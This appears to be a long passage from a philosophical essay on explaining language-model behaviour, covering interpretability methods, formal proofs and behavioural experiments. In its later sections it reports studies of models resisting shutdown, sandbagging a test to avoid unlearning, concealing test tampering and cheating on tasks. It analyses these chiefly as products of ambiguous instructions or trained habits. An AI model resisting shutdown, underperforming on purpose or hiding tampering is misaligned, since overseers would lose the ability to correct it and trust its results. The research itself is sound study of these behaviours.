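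Such explanations can still add something. The adder in M2 adds any two numbers in a fixed time, a regularity that an engineer could test without using M2 to multiply. This regularity, together with the fact that M2 runs the adder once for each unit of the multiplier, explains both the products and the timing. It is simpler than what it explains and doesn't just restate it.

The disagreement feature explains less than the adder. If all researchers know is that the feature becomes active when users disagree, and that the model tends to agree when the feature is active, they have only split the original regularity into two, linked by the feature. Even then, they could run a new test by activating the feature in a conversation where nobody has objected and seeing whether the model abandons its answer anyway. They would learn more by finding out how the feature affects the scores of "Jupiter"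 and "Saturn", or what else activates it.

Cummins can't easily accept this defence while also holding that no law explains. If the fact that the adder takes a fixed time helps explain M2's timing, then at least one regularity about a particular kind of device explains something. On Woodward's account, it explains because it would still hold if an engineer changed the numbers going into the adder. A regularity about a model's answers may hold in the same way when testers change what the user says. Anyone who accepts the first kind of regularity in an explanation of M2's timing therefore has no general reason to reject the second in an explanation of why the model switched to Saturn.

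## Formal results on what behaviour and weights can establish

Testers who don't inspect a network's weights have only a list of inputs and outputs, and many functions can agree with the same list. Suppose a network answers yes or no to each of the 1,048,576 possible strings of 20 binary digits. If testers try a million of them, 48,576 remain, and 2^48,576 functions fit the answers so far. Testers choose among these functions by assuming that the network treats similar inputs alike, which is often reasonable but isn't part of the data.

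In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved a comparable result for machines with memory. His machines have finitely many internal states, inputs and outputs. The current state determines the output, and the current state and input together determine the next state. An experimenter can choose the inputs and watch the outputs but can't look inside. Moore showed that for any finite experiment, other machines would have given the same outputs but would behave differently in some further experiment. For example, another machine could copy the one under test while counting its inputs, then behave differently once the count exceeds the length of the experiment.

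The copying machine needs extra states to keep count, so the argument fails if the experimenter knows how many states the machine she is testing has. If she also knows that it can get from any state to any other, and that no two of its states are interchangeable, a long enough experiment will identify it. There are only finitely many candidates, and she can rule out the wrong ones one at a time.

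A language model can receive only finitely many texts, so testers could in principle record what it does with all of them. In practice there are far too many, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens alone.

### Two circuits with one truth table

Even a complete record of a system's inputs and outputs would not reveal how it produces those outputs. For example, two circuits can compute exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, x and y, is 1, in different ways. Circuit A checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Circuit B checks for "x but not y" and for "y but not x", and gives 1 if either holds.

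| x | y | A: at least one | A: not both | B: x but not y | B: y but not x | Output of A and of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No set of inputs can distinguish circuit A from circuit B. Cummins's two multiplying machines could be distinguished by their speed, but A and B could easily take the same time.

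Someone who can set the values of the middle gates can tell A and B apart. In B, forcing either middle gate to 1 makes the output 1 whatever the inputs are. In A, forcing "at least one" to 1 leaves the output at 0 when both inputs are 1, and forcing "not both" to 1 leaves it at 0 when both inputs are 0.

Finding an algorithm through interventions is harder in a trained network than in a circuit with labelled gates, because researchers first have to decide which activations correspond to which step of the algorithm.

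### Intervening and translating

The most developed rule for making that decision is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models, each with a set of variables and a rule for computing every variable from others. One translation, τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm. Another, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i in a suitable set,

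τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here Lᵢ is the network after the intervention, H_ω(i) is the algorithm after the translated intervention, and Run gives the state each ends up in. The equation requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In a small network that they wired by hand, two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ represent the objects in the first pair and are each 0 or 1. Both units are 0 if the pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it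 doesn't. The translation therefore maps the two units to "match" whenever they are equal.

Given two matching pairs, the network answers yes. Researchers then run it on an input whose first pair differs and copy the values of those two units from that run into the original one, which changes the network's answer to no. The corresponding intervention on the algorithm changes its first verdict from "match" to "differ", and it also answers no. This swap is called an interchange intervention. The network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which it gives the same answer as the algorithm.

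Individual units in trained networks rarely line up neatly with an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned its task from examples, in which no groups of units matched the algorithm. Researchers found a match only after rotating the space of activations so that each new coordinate mixed several units. Most current work therefore allows a reversible alignment map, which converts activations into new coordinates. Researchers swap some of those coordinates and then convert back. On this view, an algorithm may match the network even if it matches no individual neurons.

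### Counting the accounts that pass

If such tests identified a network's algorithm, only one account of each network should pass them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then tried the two main strategies in mechanistic interpretability.

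One strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of the network in isolation and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. They then searched for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, consistent with its activations and with the interpretations of the units that feed into it. They found 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

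So many readings can arise because researchers have to choose which activations count as "on". Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, about 0.5 when just one is 1, and 1.2 when both are. The unit is an AND gate if researchers count only 1.2 as "on", but an OR gate if they count anything above 0.2. The activations don't determine which threshold to use, and each choice leads to different readings of later units.

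The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network where it fits. Méloux and colleagues tried two of the 56 candidate formulas for XOR of suitable depth on this network. Judged by interchange interventions, both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect fits for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect fit, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but the effect levelled off at around four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which contained 3,209 valid circuits.

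These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues treat two accounts as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A network may run the same algorithm in two places, in which case both accounts are true. The readings of a single circuit conflict more seriously, since a unit that is only an AND gate can't also be an OR gate. But those readings passed a test that involved no interventions, and far fewer accounts, though still more than one, passed the tests that did.

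The problem also arises outside exhaustive searches of tiny networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two research teams that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task. Each team's explanation seemed valid, but the proposed mechanisms contradicted each other.

### When the translation can be anything

A rotation is a fairly simple alignment map, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

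- It is possible to list the inputs, as it is for texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the steps of the algorithm, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are plausible for language models, at least approximately. The theorem holds, roughly, because activations that differ for every input contain all the information about the input. A complicated enough map can recover the input from them and compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. After a swap, it can set the activations to values that make the remaining layers produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map can therefore perform the algorithm's computation itself, so the network only has to pass information along.

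Experiments suggest that such maps are also learnable. Sutter and colleagues used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights, and sentences that introduce two people, one of whom gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and then uses it to pick one. With a complicated map, this algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. The two smallest models never learned the task. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, came close to a perfect fit only when the largest model was fully trained.

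If an algorithm can fit a network that can't do the task, a high fit score alone is not evidence that a network uses that algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues see the theorem more favourably. They compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who pointed out that on a loose enough definition of computation, physical systems carry out computations that nobody would want to ascribe to them. Geiger and colleagues think the theorem provides a method for controlling a network in terms people understand. On Woodward's account, explanations are valuable because they give this kind of control, so the fact that such a method always exists could be an advantage.

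This seems too generous. In the untrained Pythia models, the ability to pick the right name came from the map, which Sutter and colleagues had trained for that purpose. Someone who used the map to control the model would be controlling the model and map together, and how the two respond to interventions together doesn't explain what the model does without the map.

### Ways to narrow the choice

The simplest remedy is to permit only linear maps. This may work because information that a linear map can extract is also easy for later layers to use. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a variable in a trained large language model that requires a non-linear map, although small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do contain such variables. But researchers who assume linearity can't cite their results as evidence for it. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps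 only if there is independent reason to think that the features are linear. Otherwise researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and no one has a principled way to do that.

A better remedy is to test the account on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a complicated map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, it fitted poorly. Geiger and colleagues make prediction central to their proposal. They imagine a child who can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If the three-step algorithm explains this ability, we should expect the child to cope when arrows replace the faces. Likewise, an account of a network should predict what the network will do with inputs that were not used to find the account. Researchers also test behavioural regularities on new cases. The weakness of the remedy here is that two accounts may still make the same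 predictions about every case researchers try.

Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an account to cover the whole network, with a causal justification for every part it leaves out. They are less hopeful about using simplicity to choose between accounts, because needing one more unit is hardly a reason to dismiss a different algorithm. They also consider accepting more than one account. If two accounts both let engineers predict and control the network, the choice between them may not matter in practice.

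Looking inside a network can still be useful despite these results. When Chen and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads from one run into another to study sycophantic agreement, they needed no trained map, so the triviality theorem doesn't undermine their result. The finding that a particular head affects the answer is much safer than a claim about the algorithm that head contributes to. Researchers with the weights also face a milder problem than testers without them, because they know exactly what the network computes and are uncertain only about how best to summarise it.

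### Proofs about what a network will do

Some researchers use a network's weights to prove something about its behaviour. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for Max-of-K, the task of naming the largest of K whole numbers between 0 and 63. In the main experiment K was 4, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each with one layer and a single attention head. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

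All the networks work in much the same way. The attention head attends more to larger numbers. For example, it gives 41 about 3.4 times as much attention as 40. It then copies whatever it attends to into the output, so the network usually gives the largest number as its answer. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove statements of the form "this network is right on at least a fraction b of all inputs". Each of their proofs consists of a program that computes b from the weights, together with a mathematical argument that b can never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic steps the program takes. They compared 102 strategies, four of which give an idea of the range:

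| Strategy | Arithmetic steps | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about numbers well below the largest | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also use a cruder bound for the attention step | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 31.6% |

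The first strategy treats the network as a black box, while the second uses its structure. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this type is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on the more varied inputs made from the same numbers. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points.

The third strategy also relies on the account of how the attention head works. Suppose the largest number is 60 and the others are far below it. The head gives the others so little attention that their exact values should make no difference, so the proof assumes the worst possible values for them instead of checking every combination. If the network would still be right, the proof counts all those inputs as correct, and otherwise it counts them all as wrong. This saves time but counts many correct answers as errors.

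Better understanding produced better proofs. Proofs of the same length tended to establish a higher accuracy for networks whose attention rule was closer to the simple "larger numbers get more" pattern. Where Gross and colleagues didn't understand a component, they couldn't shorten the corresponding part of the proof. For example, they knew that the head copies numbers but not how its weights do this, so they still had to multiply out the matrices involved.

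The same connection explains why the method is hard to extend. Every simplified account leaves small errors, and a proof has to allow for the worst way in which they could combine. A hundred errors of size 1, each equally likely to be positive or negative, will usually add up to something like 10, but a proof that uses no other information about them has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices behind the attention step one by one, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof established nothing useful. Errors would have more opportunities to build up in networks with many layers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe extending compact proofs to much larger models as an open problem.

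### Whether the proofs satisfy Hempel

These proofs come closer to Hempel's deductive-nomological model than anything else in the study of networks. The weights are the particular conditions, as in the derivation of "Saturn", but the general premises now include mathematical theorems about networks of this type. Gross and colleagues have therefore derived a generalisation about the behaviour of one sort of network, which the testers in the planet example could not do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more reserved, giving compact proofs only a middling mark for their use of general laws, though still a higher one than they give circuits and other common methods.

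The proofs establish a lower bound on how often a network is right, whereas the thing to be explained in the planet exchange was one particular answer. A proof can also cover a single answer if it certifies the network as correct on that input. But it establishes nothing about the inputs it can't certify, which include every input the network gets wrong, so it can't explain the network's mistakes.

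Running the network on every input gives a valid deduction with the best possible bound, and requires no understanding of the network. By Hempel's conditions, it is no worse than the other proof strategies. Compact proofs are better only if we also judge a proof by how much of the behaviour it derives and how few steps it takes. By that standard, knowledge of the mechanism has a measurable advantage over an exhaustive list of inputs and outputs.

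But we can estimate accuracy without testing every input. Ten thousand random inputs would be enough to measure a Max-of-4 network's accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The estimate would not be a proof, but it would be much closer to the true accuracy than most of the proven bounds. A method that starts from the weights has to compete with sampling to be useful in practice.

### Estimates from the weights

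The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, reoriented its research in 2025 around outperforming random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks, as its *Competing with sampling* explains. This goal is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the conjecture is that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, then a mechanistic algorithm, which uses the network's structure, can estimate it at least as well.

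For example, suppose a single unit's input x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its output is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Estimating the average output from 100 random inputs typically gives an error of about 0.06, and halving that error takes four times as many inputs. But calculus gives the exact average, 1/√(2π) or about 0.399, without running the unit.

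Real networks feed the outputs of such units into further layers, where no exact formula is available. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method for estimating the average output of multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of plain layers without attention heads. The method calculates how cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the mean and the variance, change from layer to layer. For wide networks with random weights, it is more efficient than sampling. The researchers judge an estimate by its mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value.

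An estimate of this kind doesn't meet Hempel's demand for deduction, because it can be wrong even if every premise about the weights is true. But it avoids the worst-case reasoning that ruined the longer chains of approximation in compact proofs. Gross and colleagues had themselves suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with reasoning about typical cases. These estimates resemble Hempel's statistical explanations, except that the probabilities come from analysing the network rather than from a record of its behaviour.

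The advantage over sampling would matter most for rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in a billion conversations, a million random conversations have about a one in a thousand chance of including an example. A calculation from the weights might reveal the risk even without an example. The Alignment Research Center hopes that good estimates for the most capable models would make it possible to catch deceptive behaviour during training.

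That is a long way off. The method covers networks before training, which *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares to the base case of a proof by induction. The paper describes the next step, from random weights to trained ones, as likely to be much more difficult. Using the estimates to train one network to imitate another worked no better than ordinary training. Even tiny trained networks are hard for these methods. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, whereas the models in which Chen and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement have at least 7 billion. For most of the larger AlgZoo models, including one with 432 parameters, the organisation would consider even matching random sampling a major breakthrough.

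## Experiments that change only the inputs

Anyone who can send text to a large language model can measure how often it backs down after an objection, though nobody can yet calculate this from the weights. The tester changes one element of the prompt, samples many replies with and without the change, and compares how often the behaviour occurs.

A log of past conversations is a poor substitute for an experiment because the users decided when to object to the model's answers. They probably object more often when an answer looks doubtful, and the model may already be less sure of those answers. It could then change its answer more often after objections even if the objections had no effect. In an experiment, the tester decides which conversations contain an objection, so the conversations with and without one can have the same question and first answer.

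For the planet exchange, a tester could keep the question and the answer "Jupiter" and write three versions of the user's next message. Each version ends with "So which planet is it?", so that the model has to name one. The numbers are invented:

| User's message before the final question | Runs | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| "That doesn't sound right. Are you sure?" | 200 | 110 (55%) |
| "That doesn't sound right." | 200 | 104 (52%) |
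| "I'm reading this on the train." | 200 | 12 (6%) |

The full objection raises the rate by 49 percentage points compared with the remark about the train. The software picks tokens at random, so repeating the experiment would give a slightly different figure, and the 95% confidence interval is about 41 to 57 points. Dropping "Are you sure?" lowers the rate by only 3 points, give or take about 10, so the tester has no reason to think those words matter once the user has said that the answer sounds wrong.

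On Woodward's account, this is enough for the objection to explain the change of answer. But the objection may not explain every switch, because the model also switched in 6% of the runs without one. If objections never prevent a switch, about nine in ten of the switches after the full objection would not have happened without it.

The numbers fit more than one process, since a model might recompute the answer when a user objects or just avoid any answer the user has disputed. All 600 runs also use the same question, so they give a fairly precise estimate for Jupiter but no information about rivers or mountains. The tester would learn more about objections in general by asking 200 questions once each than by asking one question 200 times.

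### Changing one thing at a time

In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson call this kind of change to a prompt or a model's environment a "prompt counterfactual". In their experience, it is the best way to test a hypothesis about a model's motives, provided rival hypotheses predict different results.

In one case, the model DeepSeek R1 took a maths test and found a note. According to the note, someone had deliberately made the test too easy, to prevent an accurate assessment of models for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs when an earlier copy of R1 had supposedly written the note, and in 7.4% when the culprit was a whistleblowing employee. If R1 had concealed the tampering mainly because it objected to the weapons, the culprit's identity should have made little difference.

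Changing only one thing in a text is hard. Aditya and Gerson asked another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to guess a secret number from unreliable hints, and it often cheated by looking up the answer. When they presented the task as a casual game rather than a serious test, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model's written reasoning showed that the casual wording also made it more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encourages cheating. The 20-point fall may therefore understate how much the seriousness of the test matters.

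Changing one factor at a time can also miss a factor that matters. Aditya and Gerson had Kimi K2.5 improve an email asking investors for money. In the company's files, the model found a document showing that the main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It raised this in the email in 65% of runs. Changing the country to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59%, a difference that could be due to chance. But after the researchers had removed several other grounds for concern, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. The country had seemed irrelevant in the first test because the other grounds were often enough for the model to raise the issue.

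### The dispute over shutdown instructions

In 2025, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research reported a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some models interfered with an instruction to shut down (summarised in Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

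Gerson and Aditya list three possible explanations in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*. The models might be trying to preserve themselves, they might not know which of two conflicting instructions to follow, or they might have learned to complete tasks whatever the consequences.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated a similar set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* gives the results, from 1,000 runs in each condition:

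| What the researchers told Gemini | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| In advance, that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply | 84% |
| Also that shutdown took precedence over all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| Also that a newer model would replace it after they had wiped it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but with shutdown only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

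These rates are not comparable with Palisade's. Gemini was counted as complying only if it requested the next problem immediately, so even trying to submit its answers early counted as a failure. Palisade counted only runs in which a model avoided shutdown.

The last two rows are the best evidence against self-preservation. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more when told that the researchers would wipe it, and should have resisted shutdown after the task as much as before it. Gemini complied every time in both conditions. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions.

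Gemini's written reasoning supports them. When it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those failures, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge.

However, the step from 84% to 100% involved two changes. The new prompt ranked shutdown above the maths and also told Gemini to keep requesting problems. Google DeepMind added the second instruction because the model sometimes interpreted accepting a shutdown as taking no action. Some of the remaining failures may therefore have come from ambiguity about what to do rather than about which instruction mattered more. The instructions were unclear in either case, so the conclusion still holds.

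Palisade also tested clearer instructions. According to Thorstad, a user message telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Specifying that this applied even if shutdown interfered with the task reduced Grok 4's rate only to 67%, while adding that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced it to 2%.

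Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. This account and Thorstad's probably describe different placements of the instruction. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, but Palisade also tried putting them in the system prompt, the text a developer supplies before the conversation starts. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* notes that Palisade found more resistance when the instruction was there.

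BlueDot's post describes a small independent replication with 100 runs of o4-mini per condition. When the system prompt told the model to allow shutdown, it resisted in about 15% of runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's, it never resisted. The replication changed the system prompt, the user's message and the wording around the questions together, so it can't show which change was responsible.

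### Which explanation the rates support

Live Science quotes Palisade as saying that survival behaviour and ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation". Palisade thought it most likely that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, had taught some models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully. It said this needed further work.

The results for GPT-5 and o3 fit the ambiguity explanation well, since one clear sentence removed almost all their resistance. The 97% for Grok 4 is hard to explain this way, because the instruction would be clear to a person reading it. Something else must have been at work, plausibly a habit of finishing tasks. Self-preservation has the least support, because a strong drive to survive should not depend on whether an instruction appears in the system prompt or the user's message.

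The ambiguity and habit explanations can both be true. Unclear instructions explain when a model has to choose between finishing the maths and allowing the shutdown, while a learned habit of finishing tasks would explain why it so often chooses the maths. To separate this habit from a wish to survive, testers could tell a model that its next request will end the maths test but leave the model running. If it interferes as often as it does when told it will be shut down, its resistance has little to do with being shut down.

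In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, a critic argued that the experiment doesn't address the main worry. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if nobody switches it off, so a capable system will tend to avoid shutdown whatever its goals are. The critic suggested that Gemini may have reasoned this way, and that the clearer prompt only gave it a stronger reason to comply. One of the researchers replied that a drive to finish the assigned task is enough to explain the results. The results don't rule out a more general tendency to avoid shutdown, but they provide no evidence of one.

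The critic is right that finding what stops a behaviour doesn't necessarily show what caused it. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. The condition with shutdown after the task is harder for the critic to explain, because Gemini complied every time under the original instructions. If it had wanted to stay on to pursue other goals, shutdown would have left them unfinished, so it would still have had a reason not to comply.

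Gerson and Aditya describe a second case in which a frightening behaviour depended on unclear wording. DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test after reading that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would instead undergo unlearning (training to remove some of its abilities). R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, although it could get nearly everything right. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score. The researchers rewrote the materials in two ways to correct this impression. The rate fell to 6.5% with one rewrite and 4.2% with the other, close to the rate at which R1 scored that badly by mistake. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to 0%.

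Less thorough changes didn't work nearly as well. Aditya and Gerson report that when they only added a sentence saying they wanted an accurate picture of the model's maximum ability, R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. It often acknowledged the sentence and then gave reasons to disregard it. Someone who tried only this version might have concluded that R1 was underperforming to avoid unlearning.

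One of the two successful rewrites marked the passage about unlearning with a comment that models should ignore it, which might have suppressed underperformance whatever the motive was. The other is better evidence because it moved the passage into a list of past changes, with a note that the consequences still applied but that models were not supposed to see them.

### Explaining behaviour by the training task

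Palisade's preferred explanation traces a behaviour to what training rewarded. McCoy and colleagues gave a similar explanation earlier, in *Embers of Autoregression*, where they attributed patterns in language models' errors to the task of predicting the next word. Testers can check the predictions of such an explanation by changing only the input. If a model has learned to produce likely text, it should do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely string of words. A tester could ask it to reverse two eight-word lists, one that becomes an ordinary sentence when reversed and one that becomes nonsense. The procedure is the same for both, so lower accuracy on the nonsense would support the explanation.

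Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them to predict text and also use reinforcement learning to reward them for solving problems. An explanation of their behaviour may need to cite both kinds of training. Palisade's explanation is about the reinforcement learning, and it predicts that models will put finishing a task ahead of other instructions too, such as a limit on the number of steps they may take.

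Even if that prediction came true, researchers would have evidence only that the tendency exists. It might come from reinforcement learning, or from the diligent people in the text that the model first learned to predict. To find out, researchers would have to compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, which means changing the weights as well as the input.

### Asking the model

Aditya and Gerson tested whether a model can accurately report its own tendencies by requiring Kimi K2.5 to justify each change it made to the email for investors. In the runs where it disclosed the surveillance, it cited protecting investors 100% of the time, legal compliance 97% and ethical concerns 84%. In the experiments, however, ethical concerns had the largest effect, although the model cited them least often. Removing the ethical problem lowered the rate of disclosure by 30 points, whereas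 assuring the model that investors faced no risk, or that the company was acting lawfully, lowered it by about 10.

The model's answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When asked to rank its reasons afterwards, it most often put human rights first, which agreed with the experiments. When given a description of the situation and asked what it would do, it chose disclosure 78% of the time, compared with 65% when doing the task.

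Kimi K2.5's behaviour also depended on who the email was to. It mentioned the surveillance in 88% of emails to the board, 65% to new investors, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that the model's motive is mainly to warn people who could lose money by acting on incomplete information, and that a model with purely ethical motives would have disclosed the surveillance more evenly across recipients. This inference seems a little hasty, since an honest person might also see no reason to tell a landlord about a client. But the low rates for reporters and regulators are evidence against a general commitment to exposing wrongdoing.

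*Stated values revealed habits* recommends thinking of models' tendencies as habits, and warns that calling them values or preferences can mislead. The email results fit this advice, since the less impressive label "warns people with money at stake" predicts the next recipient better than "cares about human rights". Testers can sometimes support a broader label by making predictions, as Meehl recommended. *Model Incrimination* reports using such predictions to show that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because of a disposition towards less effortful actions.

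### Inferring a belief from sixteen answers

People often explain a model's choice by what it believes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether this helps to predict what a model will do. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease
- whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf
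- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

For each case, they gave the model 16 separate prompts. In three they asked how likely the event was, in different formats, and in the other thirteen they asked for a decision that depended on that likelihood, such as whether to test the patient.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. For decision j, the probability that the model says yes follows

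logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), and αⱼ and βⱼ are numbers fitted to that prompt. For example, with α = 2.2 and β = 2, a model that gives the patient a 10% chance of disease orders the test about 10% of the time. At 25% it orders the test half the time, and at 50% about nine times in ten. A larger β makes the switch from no to yes sharper.

They fitted these numbers on some of the cases. In new cases, they inferred z from one group of responses and used it to predict the others. One measure of success was how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, which guessing would do half the time. The nine models ranged from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, the predictions got the order right 80% to 95% of the time and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in responses. The predictions were much less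 accurate for less capable models.

For the best models, the formula also predicted decisions accurately in a third domain after Smolin and Wilder had fitted it on the other two. Unlike Kimi K2.5's justifications, these models' answers to a single request for a probability were informative self-reports, giving over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses together.

Some prompts described the same decision in different terms. One told the model to act if the probability was above a third, another said that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and another offered a bet at two to one. The strongest model's decisions stayed close to the instructed threshold in all three versions. Weaker models often took the bet only at a higher probability. A regularity such as "acts when the probability exceeds the threshold" is therefore much closer to invariant for GPT-5.6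 Terra than for Gemma 3 4B.

Smolin and Wilder's experiment shows that the model behaves as if it held one belief about each case. They don't claim to have shown that models have beliefs, and a sceptic can explain the results without them. If a patient's age and blood pressure affect each of the 16 answers separately, the answers will agree even though no common state inside the model connects them. To find out whether the model computes a single belief, researchers would have to look for a state that affects all the answers and change it.

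The belief may also belong to a single run rather than to the model. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, then sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation within a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the probability. So in the planet exchange, an explanation such as "it was never confident about Jupiter" might be true of one run and false of the next.

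### The case for behavioural tests

In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue that researchers should study AI agents as scientists study people and animals, by observing them and systematically changing their circumstances. They imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. A benchmark that records only the discount would rate them equally.

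In one real example from robotics, a controller that could only switch its motors fully on or fully off scored as well as conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, though such abrupt switching can damage a physical machine. In another, simple controllers that ignored their sensors were competitive with trained ones on the usual benchmarks, and they kept working when sensor noise made the trained ones perform much worse. These differences weren't visible in the scores but became obvious when someone looked at the sequence of actions or disturbed the environment.

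This is a strong case against relying on scores, but a weaker one for expecting behaviour to reveal internal processes, because the negotiators and the controllers do different things, which anyone who records their actions can see. Two systems that act alike under every disturbance, like the two circuits for exclusive-or, would pass the same behavioural tests. Cherep and colleagues accept a limit of this kind when they describe their programme as complementary to interpretability. They also conclude from the history of behaviourism that studying only inputs and outputs limits understanding.

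### Prompts that nobody has tried

Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs with the clearest instructions. If the runs were independent, its true failure rate on that prompt is probably below 0.3%, since a higher rate would produce at least one failure in at least 95% of such experiments. The corresponding limit for o4-mini, which had 100 runs in the replication, is 3%. A company that ran an agent a million times a day could still see thousands of failures a day at these rates.

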